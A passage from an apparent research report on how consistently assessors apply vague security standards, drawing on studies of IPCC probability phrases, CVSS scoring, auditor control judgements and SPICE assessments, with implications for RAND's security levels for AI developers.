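The "words only" columns combine the two groups that saw no numbers in the sentences. The median estimate in these groups was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 64% of participants in them put at least some of the phrases in the wrong order. Assessors may have similar trouble with RAND's labels for software updates, which run from "moderately frequent" to "very frequent". Double negatives in some of the "unlikely" sentences may have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

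A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The effect of such a spread on verdicts would depend on the case. If each reader used their own estimate as the pass mark for an event with a probability of exactly 70%, about a quarter would pass it, so two readers picked at random would disagree 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time. Nearly everyone would pass an event with a probability of 99%. Similarly, assessors with different ideas of "frequently" should agree about a developer that removes old permissions every day and about one that never does, but they will disagree about one that does it every quarter.

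Access to the IPCC's table helped only a little. When the phrase "more likely than not" is excluded, readers' ranges fell entirely within the official meaning 13.5% of the time with the table and 6.1% without it. RAND's Appendix B has a similar weakness, because assessors have to look up the details separately from the short labels.

Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better. The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, though many readers still contradicted a number printed beside the phrase. When the printed ranges were narrower than the official ones, the spread between readers was smaller for three of the four phrases, and 7% smaller on average. RAND's "e.g., hourly" might help less, because it is an example, while the IPCC's ranges are definitions.

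People differed widely in how they interpreted a phrase, though each person was fairly consistent from one sentence to the next. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences. If assessors behave the same way, one with a low standard for "frequently" will probably apply it at every company and so appear consistently more lenient than other assessors.

A second vague term in a sentence can also change how readers interpret the first. Readers gave "likely" a higher probability when it described "the most extreme hot nights" than when it described a sea-level rise of 4 metres. The two events differ in other ways too, but Budescu and colleagues advised authors to define an event precisely before attaching a probability to it. RAND's advice to remove unneeded permissions "frequently" also contains two vague terms, so assessors must decide both which permissions are unneeded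 and how often is enough.

These volunteers came from one American university, but *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested 25 samples of people across 24 countries and 17 languages and again found that laypeople read the phrases as less extreme than the IPCC intended. Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to keep default ranges but let authors give narrower ones when their data justify it. RAND's "frequently" may be harder to interpret consistently than any of these phrases, because probabilities have a fixed scale from 0 to 100%.

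### Ambiguity in laws and privacy policies

Assessors interpret whole rules, and a rule can be unclear in more ways than a single word can. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, sorted the possibilities into six types:

- lexical: a word has several meanings
- syntactic: the grammar allows several readings
- semantic: the meaning depends on missing context
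- vagueness: there are borderline cases, as with "tall"
- incompleteness: the sentence gives too little detail
- referential: it is unclear what a word refers to

Researchers taught graduate students on a privacy course to recognize different types of ambiguity, then gave them 50 minutes to mark up 23 paragraphs of US rules for electronic health records. The 17 students whose answers were included found an average of 33 ambiguities each in the 104 lines of text, and vagueness was the most common type.

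The students barely agreed on which paragraphs were ambiguous. All of them marked one paragraph and all but one student marked another, but they agreed little about the other 21. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two people, was 0.04. They agreed somewhat more about the types of ambiguity, with an intraclass correlation of 0.32. This is a weaker kind of agreement because two students could each count ten vague phrases without choosing the same ten.

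Massey and colleagues also asked the students whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with each paragraph, a question closer to the judgment an assessor makes. Kappa for these answers was 0.005, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The students answered yes 216 times and no 83 times, so two students would agree on about 60% of paragraphs by chance.

Students had marked an unintentional ambiguity in 89% of the paragraphs they considered impossible to implement, but in only 48% of the others. Background also seemed to affect which ambiguities they found. Students more interested in business or law found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, while the technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness. These ratios are rough because the two groups had only eight and nine students.

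Not every ambiguity on such a list will lead to a dispute. One rule required software to end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". Most students objected that the rule was vague or incomplete, but one noticed that "time" could mean a time of day, in which case the software might have to log everyone off at closing time. An assessor would probably not insist on that reading. Missed ambiguities may be more serious, since two people can each find a sentence clear and still understand it differently. Neither would mark it as ambiguous, so the study could not detect their disagreement.

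In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues tested how readers interpret privacy policies. They asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers representing typical internet users nine questions about companies' data practices. All three groups understood certain statements about collecting and deleting data in much the same way, but they differed most over sharing data with others. The experts disagreed among themselves as well as with the other groups, so expertise did not make the ambiguous passages clear.

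Agreement is better when the task is easier. In *Taking disagreements into consideration*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined a collection of privacy policies in which three people had labelled each passage by topic. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from moderate to very good depending on the topic. The labellers disagreed about whether "You can delete cookies using your browser settings" was a statement about the company's own data collection. Wang and colleagues note that such disagreements could come from missing knowledge, unclear language or different preferences, and that each cause would need a different solution.

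*A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (2016) reports an attempt to measure vagueness. Participants compared vague terms in pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn their choices into a ranking. The model gives each term a positive score, and the chance that participants choose term *i* over term *j* is the score of *i* divided by the sum of the two scores. The researchers also ranked combinations of terms, because a second qualifier can make a sentence more or less vague. A similar ranking of RAND's phrases could show which ones to rewrite first, but it would not measure how often assessors disagree about each phrase.

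### Flaws in three security standards

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues studied texts much closer to RAND's. They audited three US security standards, for federal tax data, payment card data and the electric grid. They assumed that an organisation did only what each standard required, then looked for ways its security could still suffer.

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, examined every line of the tax standard. Each recorded flaws independently, section by section, and then said whether they agreed with the flaws the others had found. The group kept a flaw only if everyone accepted it. Three of the researchers then audited the card standard and four audited the grid standard, with the lead researcher in both groups. Altogether they found 148 flaws with four root causes:

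| Root cause | Example from the tax standard | Tax (309 controls) | Cards (851 controls) | Grid (79 controls) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability: following the rule exposes data | Staff may restore a backup without checking whether an attacker has altered it | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Under-defined process: necessary instructions are missing | Staff check the destruction of every third storage device, however much data each one held | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
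| Ambiguous specification: readers could interpret the rule differently | A "significant change" triggers a review, but the standard never defines "significant" | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Unenforceable control: nobody can enforce the rule as written | Rules on guards and badges also cover people working from home | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |

Missing or ambiguous instructions account for 100 of the 148 flaws. Vague wording was probably more common than the 24 flaws classed as "ambiguous" suggest. In the grid standard, seven flaws involved terms such as "when feasible" or "unnecessary", but the researchers classed none of them as ambiguous. In the card standard, ten flaws involved actions with no timeline.

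They also rated each flaw by how likely it was to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. They rated three as extremely high risk, 25 as high, 60 as moderate and 60 as low. One high-risk flaw was in the card standard, which told assessors to look for improperly stored card data on a sample of systems, although software can search every system for numbers in a known format. Searching every system would find more of the data and remove one source of disagreement between assessors.

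The researchers agreed far more than Massey and colleagues' students did. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.815 for the tax standard and about 0.80 for the other two. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues calculated it from whether each researcher saw a flaw in each control (*How to Hack Compliance*, 2020). The researchers had long experience, months to work and conference calls to discuss problems, while the students had 50 minutes and worked alone. The researchers were also looking for threats to security, which may be easier to agree on than ambiguity. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

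Assessors who agree on where a standard is flawed may still disagree when applying it. All six researchers could recognise that "significant change" is undefined and then each set a different threshold for it. In fact, they dropped four possible flaws in the tax standard because they could not agree on how to interpret ambiguous passages. They dropped another 11 because later sections supplied the missing details, much as Appendix B does for some of RAND's labels.

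To check their findings, Stevens and colleagues asked four compliance experts to assess 49 of the flaws, favouring the riskiest. "Confirmed" meant that the expert had seen the problem or its effects, and "plausible" that it could occur elsewhere. The experts confirmed 36 flaws, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. The results differed greatly between standards. The experts on tax and card data confirmed 35 of their 40 flaws, but the grid expert confirmed only 1 of 9 and considered 7 plausible. He had helped to write the grid standards, which may have made him more generous towards them. He also said that he couldn't judge one document in isolation, because others in the series cover some of its gaps.

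All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST insists that such programmes should not be used that way. RAND's disclaimer that its lists are not a compliance regime may therefore have little effect on how assessors use them.

The two tax experts worked for New York City's cyber defence agency and could inspect their own network. They rejected a flaw in the standard's definition of personal information because the city encrypts whole tax records, which they called standard practice, although the standard doesn't require it. An assessor from an organisation that does this might read the practice into the rule and fail a company that doesn't follow it, while an assessor from elsewhere might pass the company on the text alone. The two experts judged the same 20 flaws independently, which could have provided a small test of agreement, but Stevens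 and colleagues reported only their combined answers.

None of these studies had several assessors question staff and inspect systems at the same organisation. Doing so might bring their verdicts closer, because an assessor unsure about "frequently" could ask for the logs and find that the developer removes old permissions every night. But their verdicts might also diverge if they sampled different evidence.

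## Experiments in which many assessors judge the same case

Readers who disagree about what a word means may still agree when they apply it to a particular company. Researchers have tested this by giving many professionals the same written case and asking each for a verdict. Everyone has the same facts, so any disagreement has to come from how people interpret and weigh those facts.

### Grading the controls of an invented company

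The experiment most like an assessment against RAND's lists is in *Maturity Level Assessments of Information Security Controls* (Schmitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2021). The researchers described an invented cloud company to 56 security practitioners and asked them to rate ten of its controls from 0 to 5. The controls came from ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security measures. The researchers compared the ratings with levels they had set themselves.

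For many of the controls, the ratings ranged from 0 to 5. Practitioners got about 6.5 of the ten controls wrong on average, although they expected to get about four wrong. Their ratings missed the set level by an average of 1.07 levels.

The assessors did better than chance. Someone who picked levels at random would get about 8.3 of the ten wrong and miss by at least 1.5 levels on average. But if the assessors' average miss of 1.07 levels includes their correct ratings, their wrong ratings missed by about 1.6 levels on average, so many were off by more than one level.

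The group's median rating was much more accurate than its members' individual ratings. It matched the set level on seven of the ten controls, presumably because some people rated too high and others too low. A match is weaker evidence of accuracy when the set level is 2 or 3, because ratings scattered evenly from 0 to 5 would also have a median in the middle. The median's accuracy also does little to help a company that hires one assessor, since it will get only one of the scattered ratings.

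Participants complained that the boundaries between levels are unclear. That could explain why one person chose 3 and another chose 4, but it can hardly explain a 0 and a 5 for the same control. People who disagree that much probably understood the control or the company differently, and Schmitz and colleagues did find misreadings among the answers. Better definitions of the levels would reduce the small disagreements more than the large ones.

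The number of errors also depends on whether the researchers' own levels were right. Schmitz and colleagues invented the company, so unlike an ordinary assessor they could not be wrong about the facts. But they still had to decide what level those facts deserved, which is the same kind of judgement they were testing. On the three controls where the median differed from the researchers' level, most practitioners may have made the same mistake, or the researchers may have set the wrong level.

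The spread of ratings doesn't depend on the researchers' levels, so the evidence that practitioners disagreed is stronger than the evidence about how often they were wrong.

### Scoring the severity of software flaws

Security teams also grade flaws in software, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands: none, low, medium, high or critical. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, intends a flaw to get the same score whoever scores it.

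To find out whether it does, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four real flaws each. They concentrated on three of the eight questions:

- Attack Vector: whether the attacker can strike from across a network, from an adjacent network, only locally, or only with physical access
- User Interaction: whether anyone besides the attacker has to do something
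- Scope: whether the damage can spread beyond the security boundary of the flawed component

Experienced users had told the researchers that these questions often cause arguments, so disagreement on the other five may be lower. The table gives approximate shares for each answer. The last column is the chance that two randomly chosen participants would give different answers.

| Flaw | Question | Answers | Answer in the researchers' key | Chance that two people differ |
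|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome opens a malicious PDF | Attack Vector | Network 70%, local 30% | Network | 42% |
| Adobe Acrobat opens a malicious PDF | Attack Vector | Local 60%, network 40% | Local | 48% |
| Banking app doesn't check a server's identity | Attack Vector | Network 60%, adjacent 30% | Network | 54% |
| Malicious link to a website ("reflected" attack) | User Interaction | Required 76%, none 24% | Required | 36% |
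| Malicious code saved on a website ("stored" attack) | User Interaction | Required 58%, none 42% | Required | 49% |
| Five flaws, each asked separately | Scope | Unchanged 60%, changed 40% | Changed for two, unchanged for three | 48% |

Some of these disagreements are about what a term covers. In the stored attack, the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits the page. Many participants saw no user interaction, because the victim doesn't have to fall for a trick, but the official examples count the visit itself as an interaction. Either answer is reasonable for someone who hasn't read those examples.

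The two PDF cases are harder because they look alike but have different official answers. Chrome is the flawed program and receives the file from the internet, so the attack counts as coming over the network. Acrobat opens a file that another program has already received, so the attack counts as local. FIRST has written guidance on this, but a scorer has to combine passages from two documents to find it.

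The answers about Scope are the most worrying, because they hardly varied with the facts of the case. For each of the five flaws, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged", which matched the key for three flaws but not for the other two. As one participant put it, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Taking the majority view would not have helped here, although it would have worked well for Schmitz and colleagues' practitioners.

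Half of the participants scored flaws for which the answer key covered five questions, each with two possible answers. On average, they matched the key on 2.7 of the five, compared with 2.5 expected from random guessing. The other half averaged 3.2 matches out of five on a set that included harder questions with four possible answers.

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread of random answers. It was below 0.1 for Scope on all five flaws and 0.75 for the banking app, even though two people would disagree more often about the banking app. The coefficient treats the answers as steps on a scale, so a disagreement between "network" and "adjacent", which are neighbouring steps, counts as small. A reader who saw only the coefficients would conclude that people largely agreed about the banking app.

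The effect on the final grade also varies. The official answers for the Chrome and Acrobat flaws differ only on Attack Vector, which lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.8, but both scores are rated "high". Changing only the Scope answer for the Chrome flaw raises its score to 9.6, which is "critical". An organisation that repairs critical flaws first could therefore repair the Chrome flaw earlier or later depending on who scored it.

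### Grading a missing protection

Two of the eight cases in the experiment most closely resemble RAND's controls, because they involve a missing safeguard rather than a flaw that an attacker can exploit directly. In one, a web server reveals which software version it runs, which helps an attacker look up known flaws. In the other, a router's software leaves out a setting that makes login cookies harder to steal.

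Participants disagreed about whether CVSS should apply to such cases. Some said the right score was 0, because neither weakness does any damage alone. For the web server, 9% of participants gave a severity of "none", and 7% did so for the cookie setting, compared with at most about 3% for any of the real flaws. The cookie setting also received the widest range of severity ratings.

One participant thought the formula scored one of these cases too high. To lower the score, the participant answered that an attacker would need physical access, but admitted that this answer was arbitrary. An assessor could do the same with RAND's lists. If they already believed that a company deserved SL3, they could choose the reading of "frequent" that lets it pass, and every verdict on the completed form would still look reasonable.

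### Official answers and experience

Wunder and colleagues took their answer key from FIRST's published examples, so it depends less on the researchers' own judgment than a key they wrote themselves would. But it measures whether people give the official answer, which may not be the most sensible one. For instance, many users found the official definition of Scope confusing even after reading it.

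The answer key came from the official documents, so it is unsurprising that participants who said they consulted those documents while scoring did better, and that the best predictor of success was knowing FIRST's answers to seven other tricky points. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference, and all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in people's results.

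Two earlier experiments, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, treated the scores in the US National Vulnerability Database as the correct answers. Holm and Afridi (2015) had 384 people score flaws with an older version of CVSS and found that 38% of their scores fell in a different severity band from the database's. Some of those mismatches may be due to errors in the database, since several participants in the later experiment complained that it doesn't follow the official guidelines strictly.

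Allodi and colleagues (2020) compared 73 security professionals, security students and computer science students. The computer science students were the least accurate, and accuracy rose with years of experience. Perhaps people learn the basics early and then stop improving. That would explain why experience mattered in this group, which included students, but not among people who already used CVSS at work. The two experiments also used different flaws, and Allodi and colleagues left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS had trouble with it.

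### Asking the same person again

Nine months after the first survey, 59 of Wunder and colleagues' participants rescored two of the same flaws, mixed with two that were new to them. The descriptions of the repeated flaws contained no new information.

| Flaw | People | Same severity band | Lower | Higher | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code saved on a website | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
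| Web server reveals its version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Adobe Acrobat opens a malicious PDF | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Missing cookie setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |
| All four | 118 ratings | 67 | 24 | 27 | 43% |

Of the 59 people, 68% put at least one flaw in a different band the second time. Upward and downward changes were almost equally common, so the group had not become stricter or more lenient. The changes also do not seem to come from a few erratic people. If each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people with two ratings (1 − 0.57²) would change at least one, which matches the observed share.

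These figures may be somewhat high for CVSS as a whole. For the follow-up, the researchers chose two flaws because they had divided participants in the first survey. A small change in score can also change the band, since 6.9 is "medium" and 7.0 is "high". And a participant who learned more about CVSS during the nine months might have had good reason to change an answer.

Even so, some of the disagreement between assessors must come from each assessor's own inconsistency. If an assessor would give a company a different grade nine months later, two assessors with identical standards would also sometimes give it different grades. For AI developers, this means a second assessment could show an improvement or a decline when nothing at the company had changed.

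### Financial auditors and payroll controls

Researchers in accounting began running such experiments decades earlier. An auditor has to judge a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, before deciding how far to rely on them. Ashton ran the first controlled experiment on these judgements, reported in *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* (1974). *Internal and External Auditors* (Haron, 1996), a British doctoral thesis, describes it in detail along with the experiments that followed.

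Ashton gave 63 auditors from four American firms a questionnaire about payroll controls at a hypothetical company. It had six yes-or-no questions with the answers already filled in. Two of the questions were about separation of duties, which means dividing a task between people so that no one person can both commit a fraud and hide it.

Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible patterns of answers, and Ashton used 32 of them as cases. Each auditor rated the strength of the controls in all 32 cases on a six-point scale, where 1 meant extremely weak. Ashton calculated the correlation between the ratings of every pair of auditors. A correlation of 1 means that two auditors' ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

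The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was about 0.70. Auditors from different firms agreed as well as auditors from the same firm. When the auditors rated the cases again two weeks later, the average correlation between an auditor's first and second ratings was 0.81.

These two figures give a rough idea of where the disagreement came from. If all the auditors had held the same views but applied them as inconsistently as they did, two different auditors would have correlated at about 0.81, the same as one auditor with himself. So about 0.19 of the gap between 0.70 and a perfect 1 is inconsistency within each auditor, and only 0.11 is real difference between auditors. Better instructions might reduce both, but replacing one auditor with another who held the "right" views would have removed less than half of the disagreement.

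Ashton also worked out how each auditor had combined the six answers. On average, the answers taken one at a time explained just over 80% of the variation in an auditor's ratings, and combinations of two answers explained only another 6%. The two questions on separation of duties accounted for about half of the variation. In effect, the auditors were adding up points, so a missing control lowered a company's rating by about the same amount whatever else was missing.

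Adding up points may be reasonable for payroll, but it conflicts with RAND's warning that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. An assessor who adds up points would let a developer's excellent passwords and guards offset an unprotected copy of its weights. If most assessors did this, they would agree with each other but be too lenient.

### Why later experiments found more or less agreement

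Ashton and Brown (1980) repeated the experiment with 31 auditors, eight questions and 128 cases, according to Haron. Thirty-two of the cases appeared a second time at the end of the same packet. The correlation between an auditor's first and second ratings was about 0.1 higher than in 1974, perhaps because the auditors didn't have two weeks to forget their first ratings.

Reckers and Taylor (1979) got a very different result. They thought six questions made the task too easy, so they used 36 questions from an audit firm's real questionnaire. Thirty auditors each rated five cases on a scale from 0 to 100%. The average correlation between auditors was only 0.16.

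A longer and more realistic questionnaire probably made agreement harder, but the choice of cases matters too. Ashton's 32 cases covered a wide range of good and bad answers, while none of Reckers and Taylor's five cases was extreme. Auditors can easily agree that a company with almost no controls is worse than one with almost all of them. When the companies are similar, small differences of opinion are enough to change how auditors rank them.

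This effect can be large. Suppose real differences between cases account for 70% of the variation in ratings, which gives a correlation of 0.70. If the cases differed half as much and the auditors made the same errors, the correlation would fall to about 0.37. If the cases differed a quarter as much, it would fall to 0.13. A correlation based on five cases is also very imprecise, so the 0.16 doesn't show that auditors agree much less on a realistic questionnaire.

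Reckers and Taylor's cases are probably the better guide for RAND's levels. Anyone can tell a leading AI developer from a company with no security staff, but it is hard to judge whether a developer that has finished most of SL3 has finished enough of it.

Haron's own experiment involved 64 pairs of British auditors. Each pair had one internal auditor, employed by the company, and one external auditor, from an outside firm. They rated payroll cases built from eight controls. The external auditors tended to give higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Haron concluded that the two groups judged alike and that external auditors in Britain could therefore rely on internal auditors' work with more confidence. That goes a little too far, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups judged alike.

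### Experience and personality

The evidence on whether more experienced auditors agree with one another more is mixed. According to Haron, experience made no significant difference in the 1974 experiment, in which most auditors had only two or three years' experience. Hamilton and Wright (1977) included people with up to 28 years of experience and found that agreement fell slightly as experience rose (correlation −0.20). Hall, Yetton and Zimmer (1982) also found a weak negative effect. In Reckers and Taylor's experiment, the more experienced half agreed with one another more than the less experienced half did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

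The negative results may arise because new auditors have all learned the same textbook rules, while experienced ones have each seen different companies go wrong. If so, experience could improve an individual's judgement and still make the group less consistent. None of these experiments can test this, because they measured only agreement and had no correct answers to compare the ratings with.

Hall and colleagues also found that two personality traits, dogmatism and tolerance of ambiguity, affected how auditors assessed payroll controls. Other researchers had found no effect of personality on financial judgements, so this result needs replicating. If it holds, it would matter for a text as loosely worded as RAND's, since assessors who dislike ambiguity may handle a word like "frequently" differently from those who don't mind it.

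### How a high correlation can hide different pass marks

An ordinary correlation, like the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, is unaffected if one assessor is stricter than another by a constant amount. Most of these experiments asked for a rating on a scale, while an assessor of a security level eventually has to say whether the company meets it.

Suppose assessors A and B rate many companies against the same pass mark, and A passes half of them. Suppose also that both assessors' ratings follow bell curves with the same spread. The table shows how often they would give opposite verdicts.

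| Correlation between A and B | B's strictness | Share of companies with opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Same as A's | 25% |
| 0.70 | One standard deviation stricter | 37% |
| 1.00 | Same as A's | 0% |
| 1.00 | One standard deviation stricter | 34% |

In the last row, the assessors rank every company identically but reach opposite verdicts on a third of them. They disagree more often than the pair in the first row, whose correlation is only 0.70. That correlation, the average in Ashton's experiment, would still mean opposite verdicts on a quarter of companies, even though neither assessor was stricter than the other.

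*Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* compared how the two kinds of auditor judged controls in a simple computerised accounting system. Agreement was high within each group, but the two groups differed significantly from each other. A study of only one group would have found good agreement and missed this difference.

The same thing could happen with RAND's levels. If one firm hires mainly former hackers and another hires mainly compliance auditors, each firm could truthfully report that its assessors agree with one another. A developer's grade might still depend on which firm it chose, and a developer that knew this could choose the more lenient one.

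### Grading what is likely or what is proved

Auditors can also disagree because they interpret the rating differently. In *Assessing Control Risk*, Morton and Felix (1990) distinguished agreement "in fact", when auditors give the same rating, from agreement "in principle", when they agree on what the rating means and how evidence should count towards it.

A change in American auditing standards had raised this problem. Auditors rate "control risk", the risk that a company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a serious error. Under the old standards, as Morton and Felix read them, auditors should state how high they believed the risk was and judge separately whether they had enough evidence to rely on that belief. Under the new standard, they had to start from the highest rating and lower it only as far as the evidence allowed.

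Suppose a company seems to have strong controls but the auditor hasn't tested them. Under the old approach, the auditor would rate the risk as low and note that the evidence was thin. Under the new one, the auditor would rate it as high. Another company with obviously weak controls would get the same rating, although the auditor has a very different opinion of it.

Morton and Felix gave 64 auditors from the six largest firms a description of a hypothetical company. Thirty-five followed the evidence-based procedure and 29 followed the belief-based one. Some read about strong controls and others about weak ones, and only some received test results. The choice of procedure appeared to affect the ratings, but neither procedure clearly produced more agreement. The experiment was too small to determine whether one did, with only seven to nine auditors for each of the eight combinations of procedure,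 control strength and access to test results.

RAND doesn't tell assessors which of these approaches to use. Suppose a developer says it sweeps its data centre for intruders every hour, and its managers seem competent and honest, but it keeps no records of the sweeps. One assessor would mark the control as met because it probably is, while another would mark it as unmet because nobody has shown that it is. They agree about the facts and about what the control requires, so they need a rule about what to do when evidence is missing, and a better definition of "frequently" would not help.

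Morton and Felix also explain why auditors care so much about agreement even though it doesn't prove accuracy. The right answer usually becomes known only after an audit has failed, if at all. When an auditor is sued, the defence often depends on expert witnesses testifying that other auditors would have done the same. An assessor of AI developers might want the same protection, but a government worried about stolen weights would care more about whether the verdict was right.

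### What written cases leave out

The experiments differ in how much of the work they left to the participants.

| Experiment | What participants received | What they had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitz and colleagues | A description of an invented company | What each control requires and which of six levels the company has reached |
| Wunder and colleagues | A few sentences about a real flaw | Which official answer fits each question |
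| Ashton | Six questions with the answers filled in | How much each answer matters |
| Morton and Felix | A description of a company, with or without test results | How high to rate the risk |

Ashton's auditors didn't have to decide whether the company separated its duties, because they could read the answer in the questionnaire. The equivalent for RAND's SL2 control on permissions would be to tell assessors that the developer frequently removes unneeded permissions, and then ask how good its security is. Assessors would then skip the judgment on which RAND's wording is most likely to divide them. The relatively high agreement among auditors is therefore weak evidence that assessors would agree about RAND's controls. Schmitz and colleagues' practitioners had a task much closer to a real assessment, and their ratings varied widely.

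None of these participants had to collect evidence. They didn't have to choose which accounts to check, decide whether a manager was telling the truth or notice that a server was missing from a list. In a real assessment, each of these steps could add to the disagreement.

Records of real audits suggest another influence. *The Impact Of Management Security Control Consciousness On Security Control Activities* (Kizirian, Leese and Kohlmeyer) examined one large accounting firm's files on 60 clients from 1996 to 1999. The auditors had graded each client's overall security as weak, moderate or strong. They had also recorded whether the client had particular safeguards, such as security software and physical access controls, and how seriously its managers took security.

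Kizirian and colleagues found that the auditors' opinion of the managers was related to the overall grade even after accounting for the individual safeguards. This may be good judgement, since careless managers can undermine any safeguard. It may also be a halo effect, in which a good impression of the managers raises the grade for everything else. Each client had only one set of grades, so we can't tell from the files whether another auditor would have formed the same impression. An assessor who reads a two-page description of a company has much less opportunity to like or dislike its managers.

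Managers can also dispute a verdict. Gooden-Sanderson (2014), in *The Internal Audit Function as an Auditor Persuasion Tactic*, studied what helps auditors persuade managers to accept that a control has a "material weakness", the most serious grade. The first verdict is final in a written experiment, but in a real assessment one assessor may keep a verdict that managers dispute while another changes it. The published grades would then differ even though the assessors originally agreed.

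Other features of real work could bring verdicts closer together. Most of Wunder and colleagues' participants said they ask a colleague when they are unsure of a score, and 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores. In the survey, they had only a short description and nobody to ask, whereas an assessor at a real company could ask its engineers. Many commented that they lacked the context to judge how much damage a flaw could do, which is partly why the researchers concentrated on other questions.

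Written cases can make assessors' disagreement look smaller or larger than it would be in practice. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers need data from organisations that more than one assessor has examined.

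## Real organisations and systems assessed more than once

Organisations rarely pay for the same assessment twice, so researchers have only a few real cases in which they can compare verdicts. None of them involves RAND's levels. The most informative are those in which little changed except the assessor.

### Two assessors in one interview

In 1996, pairs of assessors examined a department that wrote software for testing aircraft electronics at a British aircraft manufacturer. They were trying out SPICE, a draft international standard for judging how well an organisation develops software. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, compares the assessors' grades.

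In each pair, one assessor worked for the company, though not on the project under review, and the other came from outside. They interviewed staff together, so they had nearly the same evidence. They took separate notes and gave separate grades before discussing them.

The assessors graded practices, such as recording data on how well a process works, as fully, largely, partially or not adequate. A practice was largely adequate if it "largely satisfies its purpose". That definition adds little to the label, and RAND's entry on frequent compromise assessments similarly adds little to its own label.

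They covered 15 processes. Three of these had three instances each, so there were 21 process instances in total, with 376 pairs of grades. The last column of the table shows how often the assessors would have agreed if "fully" and "largely" had counted as one grade and "partially" and "not" as another.

| Process | Pairs of grades | Same grade | Kappa | Same grade, two grades only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
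| Four processes with perfect agreement | 105 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Software requirements | 21 | 95% | 0.87 | 100% |
| Software integration and testing | 18 | 94% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Version control | 18 | 93% | 0.92 | 100% |
| Software design | 21 | 90% | 0.70 | 95% |
| Project planning | 17 | 88% | 0.79 | 94% |
| System integration and testing | 21 | 75% | 0.62 | 89% |
| Peer review | 51 | 74% | 0.50 | 96% |
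| Writing the software | 19 | 57% | 0.33 | 88% |
| Quality assurance | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | 72% |
| Defining the development process | 18 | 50% | 0.37 | 71% |
| Maintenance | 13 | 16% | −0.13 | 55% |

Overall, the assessors gave the same grade about 79% of the time. They agreed on all 54 grades for managing resources and schedules, but on only about half of the 54 for quality assurance.

El Emam and colleagues required kappa to be convincingly above 0.4, and nine of the 15 processes passed. The software integration and testing process failed even though the assessors disagreed about only one practice in 18. Kappa is hardest to interpret when nearly all the grades are the same, as they were for that process.

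Merging four grades into two can never lower raw agreement, because two assessors who matched on four grades still match on two. Kappa is the better guide to whether the merger removed a real source of confusion. For writing the software, kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.68, so many of those disputes were about neighbouring grades, such as "fully" and "largely". For quality assurance, it fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Those assessors often disagreed about whether a practice was broadly adequate, so having fewer grades would not have helped them much.

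In three of the six processes that failed, one assessor was consistently stricter than the other. On maintenance, the insider, who was the company's chief systems designer, gave much lower grades than the outsider. On quality assurance and on defining the process, the outsider was stricter, and was the same person both times. The insider on quality assurance defended his higher grades by saying that he knew things the interviewees hadn't mentioned. He may well have been right about the company, but the two assessors were therefore not really judging the same evidence.

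For peer review and writing the software, neither assessor was consistently stricter. El Emam and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have been unclear, the four grades confusing or the evidence too thin, but they could not tell which.

The table is also hard to interpret because only eight assessors took part, and different pairs graded different processes. If one pair agreed about scheduling and another disagreed about maintenance, the difference could be due to the processes or the assessors. Agreement may also be slightly inflated throughout, since each assessor heard the other's questions and could guess the other's concerns.

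In an earlier SPICE study, El Emam, Goldenson and Briand compared two independent teams in each of two assessments. They found at least moderate agreement in both, and almost perfect agreement once they gave small disagreements less weight than large ones. Agreement again varied between processes.

### Two inspectors at one school

Ofsted, the national school inspectorate in England, ran a test in which inspectors had to find their own evidence separately, unlike the SPICE assessors. For *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), the two inspectors in each pair visited the same primary school on the same day. They attended the opening meeting with the headteacher together, then mostly worked apart, choosing their own lessons to watch and people to interview.

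All the schools had a previous rating of "good". In these one-day "short inspections", an inspector could decide that the school was still good, or ask for a full inspection. Inspectors could ask for a full inspection because the school might now be outstanding, or because they didn't yet have enough evidence that it was still good.

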